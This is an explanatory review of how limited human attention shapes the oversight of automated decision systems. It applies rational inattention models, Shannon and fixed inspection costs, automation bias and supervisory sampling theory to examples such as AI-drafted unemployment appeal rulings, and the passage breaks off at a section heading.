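# Limited human attention and the oversight of automated decision systems: models, measurement and evidence

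## What a person supervising automated decisions has to attend to

Human oversight of automated decisions means giving a person the job of watching software's decisions and the power to step in when they are bad. An automated decision system is any software that makes or recommends decisions about cases, such as a risk score, a set of coded eligibility rules or an AI agent that proposes actions on a computer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions, describes how public bodies and companies use such systems to assess benefit claims, diagnose patients, recruit staff and approve credit. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring the system and intervening where necessary,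 and judges it by how much it reduces harm.

A reviewer, the person who can accept or override the system's decision, cannot examine everything. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and economists have since built a theory around that scarcity, called rational inattention. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) traces the theory to work by Christopher Sims in 2003. In this theory, people choose what to learn by weighing the value of information against the effort of processing it. On this view, a reviewer who accepts a decision without reading the case may have chosen sensibly, if reading it was likely to be worth less than the effort.

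### A reviewer of refused benefit claims

Suppose an AI system examines claims for unemployment benefit and refuses some of them. Each refusal goes to a reviewer, who can accept it, in which case the claimant gets nothing, or override it, in which case the agency pays. In 2026 Nevada's employment agency was preparing a similar system, in which a Google-run tool would draft rulings on unemployment appeals and a human referee would have to sign each one. The tool takes about five minutes per ruling and the referee's check adds ten to thirty, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

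Every refused claimant either was or was not entitled to the money. The reviewer does not observe this *true state* directly, and often nobody does. Nevada's contract requires a 90% success rate, but success there means that state workers deemed the ruling correct, and their judgment can also be wrong. State auditors get closer to the truth. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* sets out a federal programme in which trained investigators draw random samples of refused claims and reconstruct each decision from facts they have verified themselves.

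Those audits also suggest a realistic *prior*, the probability that a refusal is wrong, as the reviewer judges it before opening the file. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, reports that 10 to 15% of US refusals of each type have been improper in most years since 2011. State agencies made those refusals, so the figure doesn't measure any AI's errors, but 10% will do as a starting point.

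When the reviewer opens the file, she sees a *signal*, an observation whose likelihood depends on the true state. Suppose the signal is crude, so that a file looks either sound or suspect, and that 60% of wrong refusals and 10% of correct ones look suspect. Of 1,000 refusals, 100 are wrong and 900 correct, so 60 + 90 = 150 files look suspect. By Bayes' rule, the *posterior*, the probability of error given the signal, is 60/150, or 40%, for a suspect file and 40/850, or 4.7%, for a sound-looking one.

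The reviewer's best action depends on the *payoff*, the value of each action in each true state. Suppose leaving a wrong refusal in place has a payoff of −4, overturning a correct one has a payoff of −1, and a right outcome has a payoff of 0. If p is the posterior probability that the refusal is wrong, overriding is better when 4p > 1 − p, or when p exceeds 20%. The reviewer therefore overrides the refusals in the 150 suspect files and accepts the other 850.

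| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal was wrong | 60 | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Refusal was correct | 90 (false overrides) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

A *miss* is a wrong refusal that the reviewer accepts, and a *false override* is a correct refusal that the reviewer overturns. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong refusals that the reviewer overrides, here 60%. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as this kind of problem, detecting a signal among noise. The catch rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who overrode everything would reach 100% but would also make 900 false overrides.

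The value of reading the files follows from the same numbers. A reviewer who reads nothing does best to accept every refusal, because the prior of 10% is below the 20% threshold. The 100 misses then produce a loss of 400 units. Reading every file reduces the loss to 40 × 4 + 90 × 1 = 250. Reading is worth 150 units per thousand files, or 0.15 per file, and the reviewer has to weigh that against the *attention cost*, which is the time, effort or other burden of becoming better informed, expressed in the same units as the payoff.

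### Approving, monitoring and auditing

So far the reviewer rules on every refusal, so each case needs fresh attention, and how much it needs depends on the kind of error. During Nevada's trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director says it has fixed these faults. A referee who knows the law can spot a wrong citation in the draft itself, but can spot a neglected document only by going back to the record, which takes up time the tool is meant to save. Without AI an appeal takes anywhere from ten minutes to several hours, so a thorough check of an easy one may take as long as deciding the case afresh. The state's award submission, NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the tool as freeing referees for critical analysis by automating the laborious parts of case review,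 but those parts included some of the reading that referees need to do to check a draft.

A person can also watch a system run and intervene only when something looks wrong. In the benefits office, this might mean following refusal rates and alerts, and suspending the system if refusals jumped. The person has to pay attention continuously, though most of the time there is nothing to find. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Users of AI agents can choose between monitoring and case-by-case approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it act without case-by-case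 approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

Auditing a sample concentrates attention on a few cases after they have been decided. The Labor Department's programme has each state investigate 150 refusals a year for each of three grounds of refusal, and investigators look only into the ground the agency gave. They examine each case closely, but the audit mainly produces an estimate of the error rate. With 150 cases and a true error rate of 10%, simple random sampling estimates the rate to within about five percentage points. That may be enough to reveal a faulty rule or a bad data feed, which the agency can then correct for everyone. The audit does not directly help a wrongly refused claimant whose case was not sampled.

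### Why a wrong refusal gets through

A wrong refusal can survive review through a failure of attention, when the reviewer does not look at it. It can also survive because the reviewer looked and could not tell it was wrong, or knew it was wrong and did not act, but these are not failures of attention.

A supervisor who skims a decision and misses an error that a fuller reading would have exposed has paid too little attention, whatever the reason for skimming. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income between 2016 and 2019, many staff processed automated debt notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to performance targets that rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy.

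Reviewers would miss other errors however long they read. O'Rourke points out that when an employer misclassifies a worker as an independent contractor, the worker's wages never enter the wage record. A reviewer who studies that record will still find too little income for the worker to qualify. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general difficulty, which is that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. More time helps little if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the output.

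Other reviewers see the error but let it stand. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change a classification, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had excessive workloads and little training, and the outputs were hard to assess, so the case does not isolate the effect of pressure from managers. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs not only access to information but also the means to intervene, the agency to do so and intentions that fit the role.

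If reviewers override only those wrong refusals they have recognised, the catch rate is a product:

catch rate = P(looks) × P(can tell, having looked) × P(acts, having recognised the error)

An office whose reviewers open half the files and recognise 60% of the errors in them catches 30% of all errors. An office whose reviewers open every file and recognise 60% of the errors also catches 30% if they feel free to act on only half of those because managers discourage overrides. More reading time would help the first office but not the second.

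### Fixed capacity and costly attention

Even when a problem clearly arose because nobody looked, the remedy depends on why they didn't look. Sims's 2003 model sets a strict limit on how much information a person can process. Maćkowiak and colleagues observe that most later work instead attaches a penalty to processing information, commonly the Shannon cost, which is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty.

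If reading a file is worth 0.15 units to the reviewer in the earlier example but takes attention worth 0.20, the reviewer accepts everything unread. Doubling the stakes, so that a miss means a loss of 8 and a false override a loss of 2, raises the value of reading to 0.30, and the reviewer opens every file. Better pay can have the same effect if it rewards accuracy. The reviewer responds only to the payoff they feel, so a claimant's lost rent matters to that choice only through conscience, a supervisor's reaction or something else that affects the reviewer.

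A reviewer with a fixed capacity who spends twenty minutes on each file can review 21 files in a seven-hour day. If the reviewer is already working at that limit, doubling the stakes doesn't raise the number. The agency has to hire more reviewers, send fewer cases to each, or make the files quicker to read.

Incentives can still change which 21 files the reviewer opens, and this may matter a good deal. In the 2023 audit of US refusals for insufficient earnings, 11.26% were improper overall, but the figure was 56.05% where the agency had recalculated the claim without applying an alternative earnings period. That group made up about 7% of refusals, so it contained over a third of the improper ones. A reviewer with fixed capacity can read more files from such a group only by reading fewer from others, but this need not be so if each file takes its own separate effort.

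The two accounts are hard to tell apart without changing the stakes to see whether accuracy changes too. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that, in a static problem, a cap on information produces choices of the same form as a penalty for using it, because the cap creates an implicit penalty. Mixed cases are also likely. Fatigue, for example, can make each further unit of attention harder to supply than the last, so that a reviewer responds to incentives early in a shift but hardly at all by the end.

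### Automation bias and the meaning of agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between overlooking problems that the system failed to flag and acting on its wrong advice. Our reviewer, who sees only refusals, is exposed to the second. Inattention is one explanation. In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency towards automation and automation bias as problems of allocating attention, with people especially prone to accept outputs without checking them when under cognitive load. But people may also follow wrong advice because they think the system's judgement is better than their own, even after reading every page.

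It is hard to decide how much reliance is too much. A reviewer with perfect knowledge would accept 900 of the 1,000 refusals. The reviewer in the table accepts 850, and so agrees with the machine less often than a perfect reviewer would while making more mistakes. A colleague who overrode 150 files at random would have the same rate of agreement as the reviewer in the table, but would catch only about 15 of the 100 errors instead of 60.

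Full agreement can even be correct. If only 2% of refusals were wrong, a suspect-looking file would have about an 11% chance of having been wrongly refused, still below the 20% threshold, and a conscientious reader would accept the refusal. A signal-detection model in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) gives the general rule that a person aided by a classifier should shift their response criterion towards its verdict, which means demanding stronger evidence to contradict the verdict than to confirm it.

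A better measure than agreement is the number of cases in which a person abandons a correct judgement for a wrong output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, credits this proposal to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. To apply it, an agency would need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's decision, but a reviewer who starts from the machine's refusal has not formed an earlier opinion.

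### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can use theory to work out what a reviewer would do given their prior beliefs, their payoffs and the effort that attention requires, and so whether leaving files unread could be reasonable, but they can't use it to determine how large that effort is. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect rational inattention to fit best where people make repeated decisions with plenty of information available, which describes a claims desk better than a sudden emergency.

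Choice data record actual behaviour, but ordinary records of who chose what are ambiguous. In *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, Caplin (2016) takes up Block and Marschak's 1960 warning that a choice reflects both what a person perceived and what the person wanted. A reviewer who accepts a wrong refusal may have missed the error or may not have minded it. Caplin proposes using state-dependent choice data, which record how often each action occurs in each true state, as in the table above. If the payoffs are known, these data show how much the reviewer's actions reflected the truth. They do not by themselves show whether a reviewer who acted on little information failed to look or looked but learned little.

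Experiments are better suited to separating a cost of attention from a cap on it, because experimenters can fix the true state and vary the stakes, the time allowed or the machine's accuracy one at a time. Participants usually play for small sums, though, and their decisions don't affect real claimants. Field records come from people doing the actual job under pressure, but workloads, rules and software tend to change together, and the true state stays unknown unless someone reinvestigates. An audit that samples only the refusals a reviewer upheld can find the errors the reviewer missed but not the ones the reviewer caught. Estimating the catch rate also requires sampling the refusals the reviewer overrode.

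## The rational inattention model of costly information

The reviewer in the benefits office could only choose whether to read a file. She had one way of reading it, after which the file looked either sound or suspect. Real reviewers also decide what to look for, and rational inattention models include this wider choice. A reviewer may check the earnings record and skip the correspondence, or read closely only when the claimant disputes the facts.

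### From Simon to Sims

Herbert Simon's 1971 essay already contains the economic part of the idea. In passages that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reproduces, Simon argues that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and suggests adding the cost of reading *The New York Times* to its price. He also argues that an office computer reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. The same condition applies to a tool that drafts rulings for a referee to check.

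Christopher Sims later borrowed a unit of measurement for attention from communications engineering. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, models a person as a channel with finite capacity in the sense of the mathematician Claude Shannon, like a modem that carries a limited number of bits per second. The person's actions can depend on observations only through that channel. Sims wanted to explain why people react sluggishly to economic news that they could easily look up. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention: A Research Agenda*, stresses that people with limited capacity choose the nature of their uncertainty as well as its amount.

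In the version that most economists now use, the reviewer solves a problem in two stages. She first chooses an information strategy, which fixes how likely each signal is in each true state. Once the signal arrives, she updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The best strategy maximises

expected payoff from the actions − attention cost

The only restriction is that her posteriors must average out to her prior. If she thinks that 10% of refusals are wrong, she cannot choose a way of reading the files that she expects to raise her estimate to 15% on average. Older models of information acquisition were much more restrictive. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that in many of them a person either learned nothing or incurred a fixed cost and learned everything.

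### How much a signal tells the reviewer

Under the Shannon cost, the reviewer pays for each unit of uncertainty that she removes. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If state k has probability pₖ, entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and with natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. Entropy is zero when the reviewer is certain and reaches its maximum, 0.69 nats for two states, when a refusal is as likely to be wrong as right. *Mutual information* is the entropy of the prior minus the expected entropy of the posteriors.

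The crude signal from the benefits office illustrates the calculation. Before opening a file, the reviewer puts the chance of error at 10%, which is an entropy of 0.325 nats. For the 15% of files that look suspect, the chance of error rises to 40% and the entropy to 0.673. For the 85% that look sound, the chance falls to 4.7% and the entropy to 0.190. The average entropy after reading is 0.15 × 0.673 + 0.85 × 0.190 = 0.262, so reading conveys 0.063 nats per file. A suspect file leaves the reviewer less certain than she was, but average entropy still falls because most files look sound and leave her more certain.

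The attention cost is λ times this figure, where λ is the payoff the reviewer gives up per nat. Reading was worth 0.15 units per file, so the crude signal is worth its attention cost as long as λ is below about 2.4. A reviewer who could choose any signal would find some attention worthwhile up to a λ of about 3.3, because she could choose the balance of misses and false overrides that best suits her payoffs.

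The value of λ depends on the material as well as the person. In *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), λ can vary with the circumstances of the choice, and clearly organised information may take very little effort to learn from. A draft ruling that cites a page for each finding of fact should therefore have a lower λ than one that leaves the referee to search the record.

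The reason for using entropy rather than another measure comes from coding theory. Suppose the reviewer learns by asking yes-or-no questions that each cost the same. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), point out that the Shannon cost is then proportional to the expected number of questions, provided she chooses them optimally. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend entropy as a benchmark, like the Cobb-Douglas production function in economics, and accept that other cost functions will suit other situations.

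### The choice formula

A reviewer who does the same thing after two different signals has paid for a distinction that she doesn't use. An optimal strategy therefore has at most one signal for each action, and economists can leave signals out and describe the reviewer by how often she takes each action in each state. Matějka and McKay prove that these probabilities have the form

P(a | ω) = P(a) exp(u(a, ω)/λ) / Σ_b P(b) exp(u(b, ω)/λ)

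Here ω is the true state, a is an action and u(a, ω) is the payoff from that action in that state. P(a | ω) is the probability that the reviewer takes action a when the state is ω, and P(a) is that probability averaged over all states. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action b, so the probabilities add up to one.

When λ is small, differences in payoff dominate the formula and the reviewer nearly always chooses the right action. When λ is large, the exponential terms are all close to one, and she chooses each action with probability close to P(a), whatever the state. P(a) acts like a leaning towards particular actions, but she chooses it as part of the same problem, so it changes with her prior and her payoffs. If all the actions look alike before she gathers any information, the P(a) terms cancel and the formula becomes the multinomial logit, a standard model of choices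 among products or modes of travel.

### When the reviewer accepts everything

Let p be the AI's error rate. Let B be the gain from overriding a wrong decision instead of accepting it, and K the gain from accepting a right decision instead of overriding it. In the benefits office B was 4 and K was 1. Setting the payoff from acceptance to zero, an override yields B if the decision was wrong and −K if it was right. If q is the share of all decisions that the reviewer overrides, Matějka and McKay's results imply that the best q maximises

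V(q) = λ { p ln[1 − q + q exp(B/λ)] + (1 − p) ln[1 − q + q exp(−K/λ)] }

A reviewer who accepts everything unread has q = 0, and V(0) is zero. The slope of V at that point is λ[p exp(B/λ) + (1 − p) exp(−K/λ) − 1]. Because V is concave, a slope of zero or less means that no larger q can do better. So a reviewer who would otherwise accept everything pays attention only if

p exp(B/λ) + (1 − p) exp(−K/λ) > 1

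Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, prove the general result, which has one such inequality for every action that a person never takes. They call the remaining actions the consideration set. Below the threshold, the reviewer's consideration set does not include overriding, and even an obvious error gets through because she doesn't look.

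With B = K = 1 and λ = 0.5, exp(B/λ) is 7.39 and exp(−K/λ) is 0.135, and the condition becomes p > 11.9%. A reviewer with these payoffs would read none of the decisions from a system that was wrong 10% of the time. By the same reasoning, she would override every decision without reading it if the system were wrong more than 88.1% of the time.

When the error rate p is between those limits, she pays attention, and the limits are also her posterior probabilities that a decision is wrong. Of the decisions she accepts, 11.9% are wrong, and of those she overrides, 88.1% are. Since the posteriors must average to p, the share she overrides is q = (p − 0.119)/(0.881 − 0.119). At an error rate of 20%, she overrides 10.6% of decisions. Of these, 88.1% are wrong, so she catches 9.3 of every 20 errors, or 47%.

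| AI's error rate | Share of all decisions overridden | Catch rate | Share of right decisions overridden | Misses per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 20% | 10.6% | 47% | 1.6% | 107 |
| 30% | 23.7% | 70% | 4.0% | 91 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 88% | 11.9% | 60 |

The reviewer lets through more errors at a 20% error rate than at 30%. Whenever she reads, the decisions she accepts have the same 11.9% chance of being wrong. She accepts fewer decisions from a worse system, so fewer errors get through. The net benefit of reading can be small even when reading is worthwhile. At a 20% error rate, her overrides gain an average of 0.081 units per case, and attention uses up 0.068 of that.

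### Rare errors and the cost of opening a file

High stakes can justify attention to rare errors. Keeping K = 1 and λ = 0.5, the smallest B at which the reviewer starts to look is

B = λ ln{[1 − (1 − p) exp(−K/λ)]/p}

which is about 2.2 when the system errs in 1% of cases and 3.4 when it errs in 0.1%. The required stake grows with log(1/p), so each tenfold fall in the error rate adds about 1.15 to it.

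Suppose instead that opening a file has a fixed cost c for the reviewer and always reveals whether the decision was wrong. Inspection gains B in a share p of cases and nothing in the rest, which she would have accepted anyway. It is worthwhile only if pB exceeds c, so B must exceed c/p. With c = 0.1, the two kinds of cost require similar stakes at an error rate of 10%, but different stakes at lower rates.

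| AI's error rate | Stake B needed, Shannon cost | Stake B needed, fixed inspection cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 4.5 | 1,000 |

If a system improves from one error in a hundred to one in ten thousand, the stake needed to justify attention doubles under the Shannon cost and rises a hundredfold under the inspection cost. The form of the cost therefore affects how quickly oversight stops being worthwhile as systems improve, and an agency that assumed the wrong form could badly misjudge whether its reviewers still had a reason to look.

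The gap comes from the kind of question the reviewer can ask. A thousand decisions with an error rate of 0.1% contain 7.9 nats of uncertainty in total, which eleven or twelve well-chosen yes-or-no questions could resolve on average. That few are enough only if one question can cover many files, such as "is there an error anywhere in these five hundred?" A database query for a known fault comes close to this kind of question. A referee who has to open each appeal separately needs a thousand inspections.

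Sims made a similar distinction in 2006 between information that people have at hand but don't use and information that they have to go out and get. A company might run a clinical trial or a focus group, or its chief executive might step outside to see if it is raining. Each of these yields one bit if the odds beforehand are even, but Sims didn't think it was useful to treat them as draws on the same capacity. The model in Ellis's *Foundations for Optimal Inattention* is closer to the inspection case. A person chooses a partition of the possible states, learns for certain which part contains the true state, and incurs a cost that depends on the partition.

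The fixed cost is probably the better approximation for a claims desk when an error shows up only in the full record. The Shannon cost becomes more plausible if the reviewer works from a screen that already sorts and summarises the cases.

### Other attention costs

The Shannon cost belongs to a larger family. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call an attention cost *posterior-separable* if it has the form

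cost = E[T(posterior)] − T(prior)

where T is a strictly convex function that rises as beliefs move towards certainty. The cost is then the expected gain in certainty, and the Shannon cost is the case in which T is −λ times entropy. If the same T applies whatever the prior, the cost is *uniformly* posterior-separable. In the wider class, T can change with the prior.

The choice of T makes a large difference when errors are rare. Caplin and colleagues mention Tsallis entropy as one option, and one version of it uses squared probabilities in place of logarithms. If T is based on that version and scaled to give the same 11.9% threshold when B and K are both 1, the stake needed for attention levels off at about 1.3 as errors become rarer. For any uniform cost with a continuous T, the cost of learning the truth is close to zero when the reviewer is already almost sure of it. A fixed cost for opening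 a file doesn't shrink in this way, so it falls outside the uniform class.

One argument for posterior-separable costs comes from the way people gather evidence over time. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) describes a result by Morris and Strack for two states that are equally likely at the start. A person watches evidence accumulate, with a cost for time spent waiting, and stops when sure enough. The lowest expected waiting cost of reaching any given distribution of beliefs is posterior-separable. A reviewer who reads through a file until she is satisfied does something similar.

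Entropy also treats every distinction as equally hard to draw. Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, imagines a screen with 100 balls, of which 40, 49, 51 or 60 are red and the rest blue, and a bet on which colour is in the majority. Under the Shannon cost, a person does as well with 49 red balls as with 40, because the payoffs are the same and telling the two apart brings no benefit. In experiments by Dean and Neligh, people found it harder to judge the majority when the numbers were close. In a benefits office, the Shannon cost would make a claimant who passed the earnings test by $10 as easy to recognise as one who passed it by $5,000. That seems reasonable if the reviewer can read the figure off a screen, but less so if she has to judge whether a doctor's letter shows that someone was unfit for work.

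Economists have proposed several cost functions that allow for such differences. Walker-Jones generalises entropy so that some events are harder to tell apart than others. Lipnowski and Ravid (2022), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, describe a cost function due to Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz that has a separate parameter for each pair of states. The cost function also affects which errors are possible. Under Shannon costs, a reviewer who ever overrides a decision will sometimes override a correct one. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (2026) covers costs under which a person may take an action in some states and never in others.

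The standard information cost depends on how much the final signal reveals, not on the work that went into each of its inputs. Someone buying health insurance may not know what the plans cover or which illnesses to expect, and clearer plan descriptions help only with the plans. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) therefore adds a parameter for the cost of finding out what the options are. A referee may similarly be unsure both what happened at work and what an order would do for the claimant. A better summary of the evidence would not clarify the order's effect.

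### A cap on attention

Sims's original model caps the information a reviewer can process, so λ in the choice formula becomes a shadow price, the payoff she would gain from one more nat of capacity. The reviewer with B = K = 1, λ = 0.5 and an error rate of 20% uses 0.135 nats per decision and catches 47% of the errors. Without a cap, if λ doesn't change with the stakes, doubling both stakes has the same effect as halving λ, and she uses 0.410 nats and catches 93%. If she is instead capped at 0.135 nats per decision, doubling the stakes doubles the shadow price but her catch rate stays at 47%. Without the cap, halving λ by making the files clearer would also raise the catch rate to 93%, so an agency with such reviewers could choose between better incentives and clearer files.

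A cap also changes the no-attention threshold. If the reviewer's capacity can be used only for reviewing files, and using it doesn't reduce her payoff until it runs out, she has no reason to leave it idle, so she will give the files some attention however rare errors are. But Sims had in mind a single capacity that people spread over everything they do. A reviewer who also answers the phone will ignore the files whenever the phone is the better use of her attention, much as she would if each unit of attention reduced her payoff.

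When tasks compete for limited attention, a problem in one can harm another. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite work by Mondria and Quintana-Domeque on financial contagion, in which investors with a fixed capacity shift their attention from a healthy market to a distressed one, and the healthy market suffers. Similarly, a surge of fraud alerts could cause reviewers who are already at capacity to catch fewer errors in ordinary refusals. Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, also assumes a limit on processing, but in his model perceptions are as accurate as possible on average for the environment to which people have adapted. Reviewers could therefore be less accurate when they face an unfamiliar kind of error.

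### Sparsity

Someone who monitors a system has to track a quantity, such as the weekly error rate, instead of ruling on cases. Suppose the rate varies around its usual level with normally distributed deviations of variance σ², and the loss from misjudging it is r times the square of the mistake. Maćkowiak and colleagues show that under the Shannon cost the person's estimate moves, on average, by a share ξ of the true change, where

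ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2rσ²))

With r = 1, λ = 2 and σ² = 4, the share is 75%, so a rise of four percentage points in the error rate raises the supervisor's estimate by three. If σ² were 1 or less, the supervisor would ignore the error rate. A long period of stable performance could lead the supervisor to believe that σ² is lower, and so to stop the monitoring that would reveal a change.

Xavier Gabaix's sparsity model starts directly from shares of this kind. Gabaix (2017), in *Behavioral Inattention*, replaces the true value of a variable, x, with a perceived value

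mx + (1 − m)x_d

where x_d is a default, usually what the person would expect in advance, and m runs from 0 for no attention to 1 for full attention. People give more weight to variables that matter more and leave out most of the minor ones. Gabaix reports that the average estimate of m in the empirical literature is 0.44, and that it is higher where incentives are stronger.

Suppose a claimant needs earnings of $4,000 to qualify. The software reports $3,000, which the reviewer takes as her default, but the documents show $5,000. With m = 0.44, she perceives 0.44 × 5,000 + 0.56 × 3,000 = $3,880 and upholds the refusal. With m above 0.5, she would correctly overturn it.

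Sparsity and rational inattention give similar answers in simple monitoring problems, but they predict different patterns of mistakes. The sparse reviewer makes the same mistake on every identical file, as would a colleague with the same default and the same m. The rationally inattentive reviewer errs at random, and models with several people usually assume that their errors are independent, so a second reader may catch an error the first missed. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that a rationally inattentive person can attend directly to a useful combination of variables, such as the gap between the software's figure and the employer's, whereas people in the sparsity model respond to each given variable separately.

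### Objections

One objection to the model is that working out the best information strategy looks harder than reading the file, so a person with scarce attention may not have enough to do it. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that people only behave as if they had solved the problem, and that they need to find a good strategy only once for a decision they will repeat many times. For example, a personnel manager who inspects hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to look at.

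Claims review is repetitive enough for this defence, but people learn which lines matter partly from feedback, and a reviewer seldom hears about the wrong refusals she has let through, so she may keep a mistaken prior for years. If she believes that the system errs in 10% of cases when it errs in 20%, then with B = K = 1 and λ = 0.5 she accepts everything and catches none of the errors. With the correct prior she would catch 47% of them. The theory can accommodate a wrong prior, but as Maćkowiak and colleagues note, a wrong prior may do more damage because it also determines where people direct their attention.

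Others worry that a theory with a free choice of attention cost can fit anything. Lipnowski and Ravid prove something close to this for choices from a single set of options. If the payoffs are unknown, even full knowledge of a person's attention cost rules out almost no pattern of choices, because nearly any feasible pattern is optimal for some set of payoffs. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) varies the cost instead, and shows that, for one given prior, rational inattention with a suitable generalised cost can reproduce the choices of any additive random utility model, the standard class in which people choose by payoff plus random noise.

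Suppose an audit finds that at an error rate of 20% the reviewer overrides 47% of wrong decisions and 1.6% of right ones. An analyst can fit both figures exactly by setting B/λ = 2 and K/λ = 2. This fit is no evidence for the model, because the analyst could fit almost any pair of figures exactly, as long as she overrode wrong decisions more often than right ones. But with the same two values, the model predicts that she will override 70% of wrong decisions and 4.0% of right ones if the error rate rises to 30%, so a second audit at that rate would test the model.

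Lipnowski and Ravid find that changing the options is also informative because, for a broad class of costs, a person's choices from a large menu often determine their choices from every smaller menu drawn from it. For example, if reviewers can accept a decision, override it or refer it to a supervisor, their choices would often be enough to predict what they will do once the agency removes the option to refer.

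Knowing the payoffs also helps, because economists can then use the NIAS and NIAC conditions to test whether any attention cost could explain the choices. Of the costs described here, Shannon's is among the easiest to reject because it has only one free parameter, and laboratory experiments have already contradicted some of its predictions.

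## Models of how a machine's advice and accuracy change human attention

In the models so far, the AI affects the reviewer only through its error rate, which sets her prior. But it can also influence which files she reads by flagging some and clearing others. She also has less reason to open any file when the AI is more accurate. Engineers studied a similar problem in pilots and plant operators decades before economists did.

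### How often a supervisor should look

In 1964 Senders worked out how often an observer has to look at an instrument to keep track of it. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, reproduce and extend the argument. If the reading has no fluctuations faster than W cycles per second, the observer can reconstruct it by looking 2W times a second. Each look takes longer if the observer needs a more precise reading. The instrument therefore takes up a share of the observer's time equal to

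2W [K log₂(A/E) + C]

Here A is the typical size of the fluctuations, E is the error the observer can tolerate, K is the time needed per bit of information and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes. If W is 0.05, A is 16 times E, K is 0.1 seconds and C is 0.3 seconds, the observer looks at the instrument every ten seconds for 0.7 seconds. This takes 7% of her time, so she could monitor at most fourteen such instruments.

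Most operators only want to know whether a reading has left its safe range, so they don't need to reconstruct it. Senders and colleagues argue that operators should look once the probability that it has left this range passes a threshold, which depends on how much is lost by looking and by missing a fault. If a look loses 0.1 units and a missed fault loses 4, the threshold is 2.5%. When two instruments need attention at once, the operator can look at only one of them, so even an operator who follows the best possible rule will miss some faults.

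Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, studied people who had to decide both when to look at a process and how to set a control in response. The aim was to minimise the cost of looking plus the average squared error of the setting. A simplified version shows what the best interval depends on. Suppose a benefits supervisor corrects the system's settings at each look, and that between looks the error rate drifts at random, with a variance that grows by s² a week. If a look costs c and each squared percentage point of drift costs r a week, looking every T weeks has an average weekly cost of c/T + rs²T/2, which is lowest when

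T = √(2c/(rs²))

With c = 2, r = 1 and s = 1, the supervisor should check every two weeks. If the system becomes steadier and s falls to 0.5, she should check every four weeks. A supervisor who checks a steady system less often may therefore be behaving sensibly. Sheridan and Rouse's participants tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best.

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can show that an operator is complacent without first specifying the best possible behaviour. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be a fault in the system's design. Bagheri and Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, built such a benchmark for a flight simulation. Participants steered an aircraft and managed its fuel while automation corrected most of the faults on a set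 of engine gauges. Each ten-minute block had sixteen faults, and the automation failed to correct two of them for one group and seven for another.

Under the model's best strategy, both groups would look at the gauges at almost the same rate, about every 4.3 seconds. Participants with the more reliable automation looked less often than that and caught a smaller share of the failures. But by the eighth of twelve blocks, they were monitoring about as well as the other group. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore doubted that these participants were complacent, since complacency should grow with experience of reliable automation.

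The benchmark depends heavily on how the model counts missed failures. Bagheri and Jamieson's model penalizes the percentage of failures missed, so missing two out of two counts the same as missing seven out of seven. If it penalized each missed failure equally instead, the reliable system would justify fewer looks, and the group that looked less might have been right.

### Advice that settles part of the question

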